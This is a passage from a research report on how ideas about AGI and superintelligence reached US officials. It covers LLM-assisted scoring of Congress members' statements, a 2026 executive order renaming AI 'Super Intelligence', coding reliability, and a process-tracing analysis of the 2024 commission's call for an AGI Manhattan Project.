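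Claude found no substantial quotes about AI from 151 members, more than a quarter of Congress, and the author left them out of the plots. The author rated "roughly 20" members as taking AGI seriously. The published list has 21 names, about 4% of Congress: ten Democrats, ten Republicans and Bernie Sanders, an independent. This fits the finding that interest in AGI shows no obvious party split. However, most of the members who score highest on concern about existential risk are Democrats. Members of both parties bring up China, but the most conservative are more likely to focus on it exclusively.

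The list describes five of the 21, all Republicans, as concerned only about losing an AI race to China: Rick Crawford, Brett Guthrie, Nancy Mace, Eric Burlison and Pete Ricketts. It describes two others, the Republican Bruce Westerman and the Democrat Elissa Slotkin, as mostly concerned about the race. Someone who got the idea of AGI from AI safety writers would probably have picked up some of their worry about losing control of it. A member who talks only about China may have taken only half of the argument, or may have heard about AGI from a company executive or a general. The list quotes Mace as saying that if America falls behind China in the AI race, "all other risks will seem tame by comparison". The quotation doesn't mention AGI, and a politician who had never heard of AGI could have said it.

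Three of the members of Congress most worried about AI safety have some technical training. Bill Foster, a physicist, programmed neural networks at Fermilab in the 1990s and says he has followed the growth of AI capabilities for decades. Ted Lieu has a degree in computer science, and Don Beyer is studying for a master's in machine learning. They may have come to their views by understanding the technology, but they are also the members most likely to have read AI safety writing, so we can't tell from their training where their views came from.

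The author calls the scores noisy. Each member's score is an average of the scores GPT-4o might have given, weighted by their probabilities. If the model gave a 60% probability to a score of 90 and 40% to a score of 30, the member got 66. A reader would take 66 for moderate interest in AGI, when the model's probability was divided between strong interest and not much. The author cross-checked many of the quotes and found at least one minor mistake, but only spot-checked the scores. A better test would be for two people to score a random sample of members without seeing GPT-4o's answers. Rerunning the study costs about $300, so somebody could also try newer models and see which names stay on the list.

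A commenter who had recently started working in policy raised a different objection, that public statements are not beliefs. A politician can say "I am concerned by X" and still vote against every bill that addresses X, because every bill has some flaw to use as an excuse. The commenter recommended comparing statements with votes. In this report's terms, the study offers some evidence of adoption but almost none of effect.

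The study also has no scores from earlier years, so it can't show when a member took up an idea or from whom. Dated transcripts are better for that. *Washington is waking up to AGI*, a June 2025 issue of the weekly newsletter Transformer, quotes a hearing of the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party. Jill Tokuda told a witness named Beall that his testimony made clear that artificial superintelligence was "one of the largest existential threats that we face right now". A simple count would record that a member of Congress had brought up superintelligence. The transcript shows that she was repeating a witness, so it records a date when she heard the idea and who she heard it from. The LessWrong study rates Tokuda as serious about both AGI and safety, but warns that the rating rests on very few statements.

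At the same hearing, Raja Krishnamoorthi said he was working on an AGI Safety Act that would require AGI to be "aligned with human values". He was using the technical vocabulary of AI safety, and working on a bill takes more commitment than asking a question at a hearing.

### Six Senate hearings

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, read a much smaller corpus much more closely. The corpus was the six "Oversight of AI" hearings that a Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. Leach first sorted the witnesses by the interests they represented, then did a thematic analysis, marking statements, usually about three lines of transcript each, and grouping them by the idea they expressed. This method can identify ideas that a search for fixed terms would miss. For example, Senator Richard Blumenthal thought that "superhuman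 AI" might be only a couple of years away, which is a short AGI timeline expressed without the term "AGI".

Leach found that senators took up three beliefs that industry witnesses often invoked: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that its development is inevitable, and that American companies must build it to protect American values and the country's lead. Senators tended to drop the witnesses' qualifications. Sam Altman of OpenAI said he hoped AI would one day help cure cancer, but added that "our current systems aren't yet capable of doing these things". At the next hearing, Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses".

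The paper offers a serious alternative to the claim that AI safety writers shaped Washington's views, because it traces the senators' assumptions to companies. The order of the hearings only partly supports this. Leach quotes William Dally of the chipmaker NVIDIA as saying that the AI genie is out of the bottle, and then Senator Cory Booker using "the same metaphor", but Booker spoke at the first hearing and Dally at the third. Leach also presents Senator Chris Coons as taking up a contrast between American and Chinese values after industry had laid it out. Coons spoke at the first hearing, and the paper's fullest industry statement of the contrast, by Rijul Gupta of DeepMedia, comes from the fifth. The senators may have heard all this from industry earlier and elsewhere, but the transcripts don't show it. The genie metaphor is also so common that it would be weak evidence of borrowing even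 if Dally had spoken first.

Leach says that industry supplied ten of sixteen participants, which doesn't match the total of 21 witnesses. The table of witnesses counts the professors Gary Marcus and Yoshua Bengio as partly industry. It has no category for people whose main concern is catastrophic risk, so Bengio and Stuart Russell, who both signed the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful systems, appear under academia or industry. A researcher studying the AI safety community would have to re-sort the witnesses. Leach also coded the passages alone and describes the three beliefs as frequent without counting them. The analysis would be much stronger if a second person coded the passages too and recorded how often each belief came up and who said it first.

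### The order that changed a word's meaning

Until September 2026, American officials who wrote "superintelligence" usually meant AI far beyond human ability. On 29 September, President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which made counting the word nearly useless for tracing that concept.

According to the law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), executive agencies must write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI" in correspondence, websites, reports, policy documents and other non-statutory material, as far as the law permits. Existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants keep their wording. The new term covers whatever federal law already defines as artificial intelligence, which is any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions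 for objectives set by people, such as a program that recommends films or flags odd tax returns. The January 2025 order that called for the Action Plan, printed in the Federal Register (2025), used the same clause to define "artificial intelligence".

The route by which "super intelligence" entered the order is unusually well documented. Hendrix (2026), in *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?*, begins with a July 2025 speech in which Trump said he couldn't stand the word "artificial". In December he suggested "supreme intelligence". On 19 September 2026 he polled his followers on several names, and three days later he announced "Super Intelligence" at the United Nations. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, reports that in a poll of more than 50,000 votes, 65% preferred "super intelligence" to "superior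 intelligence". Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, notes that the name was already a term of art. Trump may well have heard it from someone in the AI industry, but his stated objection was to the old name, and nothing in this history suggests he was adopting Bostrom's idea.

The administration's website has replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", but the policy is still the one from 2025. The introduction to the July 2025 Action Plan opens with the United States in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence. By mid-October 2026 the home page of ai.gov, titled *President Trump's SI Strategy and Action Plan*, had the United States "in a race to achieve global dominance in super intelligence". A later version, titled *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, has "America is in a race for Super Intelligence". Anyone who knows the AI safety literature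 would take that last sentence to mean that the country is trying to build a machine that outstrips humanity.

Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026), a page on a small tracking site, reports that ai.gov used "AI" 45 times and "Super Intelligence" not at all on 2 October. By 29 October, "AI" had disappeared from the ai.gov page. A researcher plotting the counts from those two dates would see a government drop one subject and take up another within four weeks.

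The renaming also extends to earlier policies. When Trump launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025, the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) described it as an effort to use "artificial intelligence (AI)" in research. The new website calls it an "SI-for-Science initiative" and puts the 2025 date above the new description. The July 2025 order that Ballotpedia lists as *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* has become "The American SI Stack". According to Inside the Suits, the White House's fact sheet on the renaming also refers to the Biden administration's "SI policies". A researcher who collects these pages today and dates each passage by the policy it describes will place the start of talk about superintelligence at least a year too early. Using archived copies and recording the date of each one avoids this error.

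Officials have not switched from "AI" to "Super Intelligence" all at once, so government documents contain both terms. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026), published in *Newsweek* on 6 December 2026, reported that agencies were mostly complying but that several top ones still used both. Weeks earlier, the State Department had sent a cable ordering the new wording in emails, speeches, websites and titles, according to *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026). Yet the department's page on Pax Silica, an initiative on AI supply chains, calls it a flagship effort on "Super Intelligence" and also uses "AI" four times. The Department of Energy announced awards to advance "Super Intelligence for science", but half of the 12 Office of Science projects on its list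 have "AI" in their names.

Other agencies had failed to use the new term earlier. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Trump's "Super Intelligence" Rebrand Meets Uneven Adoption* (2026) relays that the Pentagon announced a project using the old term the day after the order, and that recent press releases from Health and Human Services didn't use the new one. For a few months, then, the ratio of "SI" to "AI" in an agency's documents mainly reflects how quickly its web editors adopt the new term. It may also reflect loyalty to the president, but it doesn't show what the agency expects from the technology.

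The order doesn't cover Congress or the states, which makes their documents more useful. Giella quotes Ted Lieu's promise that Congress will use "SI" only for a frontier model that is close to, or has reached, the "high bar of super intelligence". Governor Gavin Newsom has ordered California's agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence". If mentions of superintelligence rise in congressional hearings as well as in agency reports, the renaming alone is less likely to explain the increase, although members of Congress may pick up the president's phrase. Researchers should at least count mentions separately for each branch of government.

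### Coding the sense of each use

Coders can correct the count by sorting each use of the word by meaning. A workable scheme has four codes: AI in general, AI far beyond human ability, a name or quotation, and unclear. For most passages, it is enough to replace the word with "artificial intelligence" and check whether the sentence loses any meaning. Immigration and Customs Enforcement has asked companies for "SI-powered" surveillance, and "AI-powered" would mean the same thing, but Tokuda's question about superintelligence as an existential threat would lose its point.

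Spelling helps a little in telling the two uses apart. The order spells the term as two capitalised words, whereas the technology industry usually spells it as one lower-case word. But a coder who relied on spelling would misclassify a Federal Trade Commission press release issued after the order, which used the single word, apparently by mistake, and the mid-October version of ai.gov, which used two words without capitals.

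Some passages are hard for anyone to classify. Talking about a government website, Trump said "Whoever wins Super Intelligence wins" and added that there would probably be no second place. Under his own order, the term means AI in general. But the claim that the first to reach it wins everything is close to the idea of a decisive strategic advantage, and he could have made it just as well using the old name. It therefore makes sense to code the term as "AI in general" and the claim separately as "lasting dominance".

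Suppose 200 agency documents discuss AI in a quarter before the order, and four of them use "superintelligence", all in the strong sense. In a quarter after the order, 150 out of 200 use the word, but only five use it in the strong sense. The plain count rises from 2% of documents to 75%, while the coded count, which includes only the strong sense, rises from 2% to 2.5%, or by one document. To follow interest in AI as a whole, the researcher adds the counts for "AI" and "SI", because otherwise the subject will seem to vanish from federal documents.

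Two people should code the same sample without consulting each other. Their raw agreement can flatter them, because when nearly every use has the ordinary sense they will agree most of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Say there are only two codes, each coder gives 90% of the uses the ordinary sense, and they agree on 94 out of 100. By chance they would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. Kappa is then (0.94 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), about 0.67, which is respectable but much less impressive than 94%. The six disagreements are worth discussing one by one, since they usually show where the definitions of the codes are vague.

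A language model can do the first pass over thousands of documents, as in the study of Congress. But when the strong sense of a term is rare, even a small error rate can make most of the flagged passages wrong. If 10 uses out of 1,000 have the strong sense, and the model finds all 10 but mislabels 2% of the others, it will flag about 30 passages, 20 of them wrongly. A person can read 30 passages in an afternoon and remove the false ones. Strong uses that the model missed are harder to catch, so the same person should also read a random sample of the passages it did not flag.

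## Process tracing: the 2024 call for an AGI Manhattan Project

Process tracing is a method for explaining why a group wrote what it did, which counts and citations seldom do, though they can cover hundreds of documents. The researcher lists rival explanations of a single event, works out what evidence each would have left, and looks for that evidence. The American commission's November 2024 proposal is a good case because people disagree about its origins and a fair amount of the record is public.

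### The four tests

In *Guide to Methods for Students of Political Science* (1997), the political scientist Stephen Van Evera described four kinds of evidence, which differ in how certain and how unique an explanation's predictions are. A prediction is certain if the evidence has to exist when the explanation is true, and unique if no other explanation predicts it.

A hoop test rests on a prediction that is certain but not unique. A murder suspect must have been in the state that day, so proof that they were abroad clears them, but proof that they were in the state doesn't show they are guilty. A smoking-gun test rests on a prediction that is unique but not certain. Being caught with a smoking gun strongly implicates a suspect, but few murderers are caught that way, so the absence of a gun does little to clear them. Van Evera's example of a doubly decisive test is a bank camera that records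 the robbers' faces, which convicts the people in the picture and clears everyone else. A straw in the wind is evidence that points one way without settling the question.

David Collier, in *Understanding Process Tracing* (2011), restated the tests in terms of necessity and sufficiency. Passing a hoop test is necessary for accepting an explanation, and passing a smoking-gun test is sufficient. Real evidence is rarely so clean, since a murderer abroad could have hired someone. Tasha Fairfield and Andrew Charman, in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing* (2017), therefore work with likelihood ratios directly, which turns the four tests into regions of one continuous scale. These probabilities are typical of each:

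| Test | Chance of the evidence if the explanation is true | Chance if the rival is true | Ratio if found | Ratio if missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 0.67 |
| Hoop | 95% | 50% | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| Smoking gun | 20% | 1% | 20 | 0.81 |
| Doubly decisive | 95% | 5% | 19 | 0.05 |

Suppose a ratio of 10 or more counts as strong support and 0.1 or less as strong evidence against. A smoking gun then gives a ratio of at least 10 when found, but only slightly below 1 when missing. A hoop test gives a ratio of 0.1 or less when the evidence is missing, but only slightly above 1 when it is found. Doubly decisive evidence meets both thresholds, and a straw in the wind meets neither. These thresholds are only a convention, and a researcher who reports the ratio itself doesn't need them.

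Fairfield and Charman also insist that rival explanations be specific and mutually exclusive. "The essay caused it" can't be tested against "the essay didn't cause it", because nobody can say how likely a footnote or an interview would be if the cause were some unspecified alternative.

### What the commission wrote

Congress created the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission in 2000 to report on the security implications of trade with China. It has twelve members and a professional staff. According to the 19 November letter at the front of its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), all twelve voted for the report, after six public hearings with 59 witnesses and briefings, some of them classified. The text was current as of 11 October. The commissioners made 32 recommendations and named ten as the most important. The first was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated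 to racing to and acquiring" AGI.

Under the 2024 call for an AGI Manhattan Project, Congress would let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies. It would also direct the secretary of defense to give AI supplies a "DX" rating, the highest priority in the system that determines which orders American suppliers must fill first.

The recommendation comes at the start of *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), a chapter that spends more than twenty pages on AI. Those pages cover chips, cloud computing, models, data and Chinese military purchases, but do not make a case for AGI. *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, an article in the AI newsletter Obsolete, pointed out on the day of publication that the 793-page report mentions AGI only a handful of times, always where it recommends the race. The report also offers no evidence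 that China was racing to AGI. The chapter itself finds that the United States leads in most of the building blocks of AI.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) breaks the argument for racing into four assumptions: AGI is feasible soon, whoever controls it gains a decisive strategic advantage, a country's security depends on who controls it, and some rival is racing or is likely to. The commission's call for a Manhattan Project depends on something like all four, but its chapter doesn't argue for any of them in the case of AGI, so the commissioners must have brought most of the argument from elsewhere.

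The commission also defines AGI oddly, as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains" that "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". A machine that only equalled people would meet the first half of the definition but not the second, which is closer to superintelligence. MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, quoted the second half with "usurp" in place of "surpass". Obsolete quoted it with "surpass" on the day of publication, and the chapter on the commission's website also uses that word. A reporter copying the sentence is unlikely to have written "usurp" by accident, so two versions probably circulated, and "usurp" looks like a drafter's slip that somebody later corrected.

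Obsolete also lists technical mistakes in the body of the chapter, including a reference to a nonexistent product called "ChatGPT-3" and a description of OpenAI as "a closed model". The staff who wrote those pages seem not to have been close to the AI companies or to the people who write about AGI. A commissioner probably added the recommendation to a chapter the staff had written about other things.

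### "Situational Awareness"

People who look for an outside source usually name Leopold Aschenbrenner's book-length essay, published on 4 June 2024. *AI Timelines and National Security* (Kannegieter, 2024) notes that Aschenbrenner had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which was set up to find ways to control AI smarter than people. In the essay, he argued that by about 2027 AI could do the work of an AI researcher, that an intelligence explosion would soon follow, and that the resulting superintelligence would give its owner a "decisive economic and military advantage". He also wrote at length about protecting the AI laboratories from Chinese spies and keeping superintelligence under control.

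In *The Project*, the fourth part of the essay, Aschenbrenner recounts how the physicist Leo Szilard's warnings about an atomic bomb were mocked until experiments convinced most of his colleagues and the government took over. Aschenbrenner expected officials to start taking AGI seriously in the same way. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* says he "both calls for and expects" a new Manhattan Project. Someone who adopts his proposal may therefore believe they are accepting a forecast.

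The essay reached people in national security quickly. Kannegieter's critical response appeared on 2 August in *Lawfare*, which many government lawyers and security officials read. There is much less evidence of how the essay affected its readers. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say only that it was "reportedly" influential in US policy circles. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on how to secure such a programme, credits Aschenbrenner with bringing the idea into the mainstream, but adds that people in Silicon Valley's AI scene had discussed it for years. Some of those who spoke to Fortune (2025) thought his ideas were less new than "unusually well-packaged and well-timed". If they are right, it will be hard to tell whether someone got these ideas from the essay or from conversations in San Francisco.

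The essay passes the most basic hoop test because it was published four months before the commission closed its text. The twelve commissioners and their staff all worked on technology and China, so it would be surprising if none of them had heard of it by October. Such exposure is weak evidence of influence, though, because the subject was so fashionable.

Aschenbrenner's essay and the recommendation both link AGI to the Manhattan Project and to a race with China. But the recommendation gives no date and doesn't mention an intelligence explosion, spies in the laboratories or keeping control of the system. It also defines AGI as a system that beats the sharpest minds at everything, a higher bar than the expert colleague Aschenbrenner usually meant. The essay's title phrase, "situational awareness", appears in the chapter on page 201, but in a passage about how AI could help Chinese commanders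 follow a battle, so a keyword search for the title would produce a false match.

### Michael Kuiken and Jacob Helberg

In early 2025 Axios interviewed two of the commissioners about the proposal. One of them, Michael Kuiken, said that "when I put this idea on the table" he had told his colleagues to assume that China might surprise them at any time with how advanced it was, and not to count on the intelligence agencies to warn them. He described the Apollo programme and the Manhattan Project as contracts with industry, and said the AGI programme would have to work the same way.

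Kuiken may have overstated his own role, and he was speaking some months after the event. But Randall Schriver, the commission's vice chair, took part in the same interview, and the published excerpt has no objection from him. Kuiken was still making the argument in May, when The Washington Times (2025) reported him telling an audience that he assumed China's best AI was "behind the curtain". The interview is close to a smoking gun for the claim that Kuiken made the proposal, but only a straw in the wind on whether he got the idea from Aschenbrenner. He could have read the essay in June and spoken up in September. He doesn't mention it in the interview, but Axios condensed the conversation and may have cut a reference to it.

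Kuiken could also have encountered the idea elsewhere in his career. According to a biography on the U.S. Chamber of Commerce website, he worked in the Senate for almost 23 years, including more than 12 on the staff of the Armed Services Committee. That experience would explain how DX ratings and multiyear contracting got into a recommendation about AGI. He then became national security adviser to Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, and "played a key role in establishing and managing" the Senate's AI Insight Forums.

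The Senate AI Working Group held nine private forums in the autumn of 2023, at which senators questioned outside experts, after three briefings for senators that summer. Malo Bourgon, the head of MIRI, took part in the eighth forum, on the risks of AI, and submitted a written statement. Someone who helped manage the series would very probably have encountered the safety community's own version of the argument about AGI half a year before Aschenbrenner published anything.

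A third route runs through a think tank, the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP). In *Statements From The Second Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*, Schumer's office lists SCSP's president, Ylli Bajraktari, as a speaker. Kuiken's biography describes him as an expert adviser to SCSP but gives no start date. In January 2025 SCSP published a memo to the US president, *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)* (2025), asking for several "moonshot" programmes modelled on efforts such as the Manhattan Project.

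The memo came out too late to be the commission's source, but it cites an article by Bajraktari on "the Artificial General Intelligence presidency" that was published on 30 September 2024, eleven days before the commission's cut-off date. The commission might have taken the idea from SCSP, or SCSP from Kuiken. They might also have developed it together, in conversations that neither document cites. The two documents don't mean quite the same thing by AGI. SCSP treats AGI as coming in levels, with the next level due that year, and cites a paper on levels of AGI and a blog post by Sam Altman. It cites neither Aschenbrenner nor the commission.

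Jacob Helberg is the other commissioner whose views are on record. On the day of publication, Martina and Tong (2024) of Reuters quoted him as saying that "China is racing towards AGI". His commission had assumed this without printing any evidence for it. They described him as a senior adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, which sells AI software to the US military, so he could have heard about AGI through contacts at the company. Such a company might also gain from a large government programme, so commercial interests could explain the recommendation just as well as ideas about AGI could.

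Helberg had also given an opening statement at the commission's hearing of 1 February 2024, *Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition* (2024), on which the chapter draws. If the public transcript shows Helberg, Kuiken or a witness arguing for a race to AGI, Aschenbrenner's essay can't have introduced the commission to the idea, because it was published four months later. If no one mentioned AGI, that would prove less, since commissioners don't say everything they think at hearings.

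### Four explanations compared

At least four explanations deserve a hearing:

- **Research.** The commission's hearings and briefings persuaded it that China was racing to AGI.
- **Essay.** The commission made the recommendation because of Aschenbrenner's essay and would not have made it otherwise.
- **Contacts.** A commissioner had learned about AGI from people in the Senate, the AI companies or think tanks, and would have proposed the programme even if Aschenbrenner had written nothing.
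- **Habit.** The commission tends to ask for a big national effort in whatever technology looks important, and "AGI" was the name going round that year.

Habit is a plausible explanation for the commission's recommendation. The chapter opens by claiming that whichever country secures a lead in key technologies "will tip the balance of power in its favor", which the commission could have written about almost anything. Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025) reports that a year later the commission urged Congress to launch a sweeping quantum technology programme, on the ground that whoever leads in the field will control the encryption of the digital economy. That proposal can be explained without an essay about AGI. But Kuiken's term ran to the end of 2025, so the proposal may reflect his habits as much as the commission's. Reports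 from before he joined would be a fairer test.

The table gives a rough probability of finding each piece of evidence under each explanation. The four explanations start level, at 25% each.

| Evidence | Research | Essay | Contacts | Habit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI appears only around the recommendations | 5% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| "AGI" joined to "Manhattan Project" in the autumn of 2024 | 20% | 60% | 30% | 10% |
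| Procurement measures, and none of the essay's more distinctive arguments | 50% | 20% | 50% | 50% |
| Kuiken's account, which credits neither the essay nor any intelligence about China | 5% | 20% | 40% | 20% |
| **Probability after all four** | **under 1%** | **25%** | **64%** | **11%** |

The research hypothesis fails a hoop test. If months of hearings had turned up a Chinese race to AGI, the chapter would almost certainly describe it. The omission doesn't rule the hypothesis out, because the commission can put sensitive findings in a classified annex, but Kuiken's argument makes secret evidence unlikely. Kuiken told colleagues to assume the worst because the intelligence agencies might miss a Chinese AGI project, and there would have been little reason to say so if they had all seen secret evidence of one. Even if both of the 5% figures should be 20%, the probability of the research hypothesis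 is only about 7%.

The best evidence for the essay's influence is that the call paired AGI with the Manhattan Project a few months after Aschenbrenner had made that pairing famous. This favours the essay over contacts as the explanation by only two to one, because the Manhattan Project comparison is so old. Gubrud's 1997 paper mentioned a Manhattan Project for nanotechnology, and politicians in Washington have called for Manhattan Projects on energy, cancer and much else. The chapter also discusses the national programme that gave China its atomic bomb in 1964, so the drafters already had a similar comparison to draw on.

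The missing arguments are weak evidence against the essay's influence, because the recommendation is short. The contracting clause alone is not evidence against it, since Aschenbrenner also expected the government to work through something like defence contracts with AI and cloud companies.

Fairfield and Charman suggest expressing such weights in decibels (ten times the base-10 logarithm of the likelihood ratio) because people find adding easier than multiplying. In the comparison between the essay and contacts as explanations, the Manhattan Project pairing adds 3 decibels for the essay, the missing arguments subtract 4 and Kuiken's account subtracts 3. The total is 4 decibels against the essay, a likelihood ratio of 0.4.

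That is a small margin, and it depends on guesses. Another researcher might think that a borrower would quite often drop Aschenbrenner's more exotic claims before showing the idea to eleven colleagues, and quite often not mention him to a reporter. Raising those two figures in the essay column from 20% each to 40% and 30% puts the essay at 51% and contacts at 42%. No reasonable set of numbers makes the research explanation plausible, but changes of this size can determine whether the essay or contacts comes out ahead.

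The real history could also be a mixture, with Kuiken learning about AGI in the Senate and picking up the Manhattan Project comparison from Aschenbrenner. Under the definitions, the classification then depends on what he would have done without the essay. If he would have proposed much the same thing under another name, the case belongs under contacts.

All of this concerns how the proposal reached the commission. Eleven other commissioners then voted for it, and they may have had different reasons. Habit seems to explain the vote better than it explains the proposal, since a commission that already believed in first-mover advantages wouldn't have needed much persuading.

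### If the essay was not the source

Members of the safety community who felt guilty about the commission's proposal mostly had Aschenbrenner in mind. But even if no commissioner had read his essay, the community may have contributed to the recommendation in other ways. MIRI was at the Senate forums. Executives of AI companies had been reading safety writers for years before they began briefing politicians. Even a newspaper article about AGI may go back to a researcher who was trying to warn people.

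Suppose, again for illustration, that the probability that the idea passed through the safety community on its way to the commission is 95% if the essay was the source, 60% if it was contacts, 40% if it was habit and 20% if it was research. Weighted by the results in the table, the overall probability is about 67%. If we rule out the essay completely and share its 25% among the other explanations in proportion, the overall probability falls only to 57%.

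The 60% matters most in that calculation, but it has the least evidence behind it. It depends on who told Kuiken and the other commissioners about AGI, and where those people got the idea. The criterion of passing through the community is also easy to meet. An executive who had read Bostrom years earlier would meet it, even if they would have wanted a government AGI programme without the community's influence.

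### Records that would decide it

Dated drafts of the recommendation would be the most useful documents. A draft from before 4 June 2024 that already called for a race to AGI would almost rule out the essay as the source of the idea. If the idea first appeared in a draft from July, the essay and contacts would both remain possible sources, but an email from the same week with a link to *Situational Awareness* would be smoking-gun evidence for the essay.

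Kuiken must have proposed the idea to his colleagues somehow, perhaps in a memo or a few lines before a meeting. Federal law on advisory committees requires minutes, and Congress passed an amendment in 2005 on how that law applies to the commission, so a record of the discussion may exist. It might show whether anyone objected and why AGI came first among the ten key recommendations. The classified annex would settle what is still uncertain about the research explanation, but only people with clearance can read it.

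The slip in the definition is also worth tracing. If "usurp the sharpest human minds" appeared in a briefing paper, a company's slides or an SCSP draft from before October 2024, the researcher would have a likely source for the wording and someone to ask about the rest.

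## Asking officials where their views on AGI came from

Researchers would have to ask Michael Kuiken what he had read and who had talked to him, because even a complete set of the commission's drafts wouldn't show this. They could use an elite interview, which covers a particular decision the person took part in, or an oral history, a longer recorded account of a person's career that is usually kept in an archive. Speakers can often keep an oral history closed for some years, so oral histories are franker but take longer to appear. Several officials who worked on AI have already talked to journalists and podcasters. Those interviews are a starting point, though few of the questions were about where the officials' ideas came from.

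### Choosing whom to ask

*Process Tracing and Elite Interviewing* (Tansey, 2007) argues against random sampling when tracing a decision, because a random sample may miss the few people who made it. It is better to start with people whose positions involved them in the decision and then ask them who else mattered. Using both methods helps because choosing people by position includes some who had the right title but did nothing, while referrals tend to lead to the first person's friends. An official who worries about AGI will probably recommend others who worry about it, so a researcher should start several chains of referrals in different departments.

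Senior officials don't always know how a decision was made. Gonzalez-Ocantos and Masullo (2024), in *Aligning Interviewing with Process Tracing*, give the example of Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington during the Cuban missile crisis. He learned of the Soviet missiles in Cuba only after the Americans had found them, though he seems an obvious person to ask about the decision to put them there. A national security adviser may likewise know less about where a paragraph on AGI came from than the junior official who drafted it.

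The order of interviews matters too. A researcher studying Colombian villages that organised to protect themselves during the civil war interviewed villagers before former fighters. He trusted the fighters less, and by the time he spoke to them he knew what to ask and what they might leave out. For AGI, it makes sense to start with the people who briefed officials, since they may still have the dates, slides and guest lists. Those records are better evidence of their influence than their opinions, because they have a reason to exaggerate it.

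Gonzalez-Ocantos and Masullo suggest that researchers stop interviewing when people in the same position start repeating one another. But colleagues compare memories, and a White House team may have settled on a shared story years ago, so the researcher should first try to find someone who lost the argument.

### Unprompted answers

The most valuable answers are those the interviewer did nothing to suggest. Gonzalez-Ocantos wanted to know whether human rights groups in Latin America had changed judges' minds by teaching them international law. He prepared four questions for one judge. The first was how the judge had thought about human rights cases in the 1990s, the second was about legal ideas as an obstacle, the third was how the judge became convinced that there was a way around it, and only the fourth mentioned the groups' teaching. He needed only the first, because the judge answered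 it by describing both the lack of legal arguments and the groups that had supplied them.

Judges have good reason not to admit that they didn't know the law, or that groups with cases before the court taught it to them. Testimony that embarrasses the speaker is therefore more credible.

An unprompted mention of *Situational Awareness* is stronger evidence that it changed an official's view of AGI than a yes to a direct question. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 20% chance that the essay changed an official's view. Asked an open question about what changed it, perhaps 30% of officials whom the essay had influenced would mention it, and 3% of the others. A mention is then ten times as likely if the essay influenced the official, and raises the researcher's estimate from 20% to 71%. If the interviewer instead asks "Did *Situational Awareness* influence you?", perhaps 80% of the influenced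 officials would say yes, but so might 40% of the others, out of politeness or because they had liked the essay. A yes then raises the estimate only to 33%. If an official answers the open question without mentioning the essay, that is weak evidence against its influence, and lowers the estimate only to about 15%.

### Recall and self-justification

Even honest people are often wrong about why they believe things. When asked to explain a judgement, they tend to give a plausible reason, which may not be the real one. In a 1977 article, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described offering shoppers a choice of four identical pairs of stockings. The rightmost pair was by far the most popular, but no one gave its position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered.

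People also misremember what they used to think. Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students to estimate the chances of various outcomes of President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union, and later asked them to recall their estimates. For outcomes they believed had happened, the students tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they had. Many officials will likewise sincerely remember expecting the AI progress of 2026, whether or not they did.

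Pride makes officials' accounts of where their views came from less reliable. An official who first read about an intelligence explosion on a web forum, and later heard about it from the head of a company, may remember only the company head, or claim to have worked the idea out alone.

Serving officials also speak for a government, which limits what they can say. When Ben Buchanan, President Biden's adviser on AI, gave an interview 42 days before leaving office, the interviewer acknowledged that Buchanan couldn't "talk about all of it" (The Cipher Brief, 2024). Leaving office removes only some of the limits. In an interview republished as Reader Supported News' *America's Greatest Threat to Democracy Comes From Within*, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, declined to reveal what he had once advised Biden about arming Ukraine, because he doesn't share private advice to the people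 he serves. Ideas often have their effect through private advice, so officials are least willing to discuss the most important link.

### What Biden's advisers have said

The table grades the main public statements as evidence about AGI, using the three links of exposure, adoption and effect.

| Official | Exposure | Adoption | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben Buchanan | Strong, with dates | Strong on computing power, less clear on AGI | Some, on chip controls |
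| Jake Sullivan | Strong | Partial: AGI soon is a possibility to plan for | Weak |
| Unnamed Biden officials | None | Strong on a race with China, weak on AGI | Weak |
| JD Vance | Strong | Weak | None |
| Rishi Sunak | Strong | Strong in public | Some |
| Sriram Krishnan | Implied | Rejects imminent AGI | Unknown |

Buchanan's account is the most useful. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, a podcast recorded in late 2025, he said he became interested in AI in 2014 or 2015 and became convinced between 2018 and 2020 that computing power was important. He gave most credit to a 2020 paper by Dario Amodei and others who later founded Anthropic. The paper was about scaling laws, which describe how AI systems improve as developers use more computing power. GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released that year, gave him further evidence.

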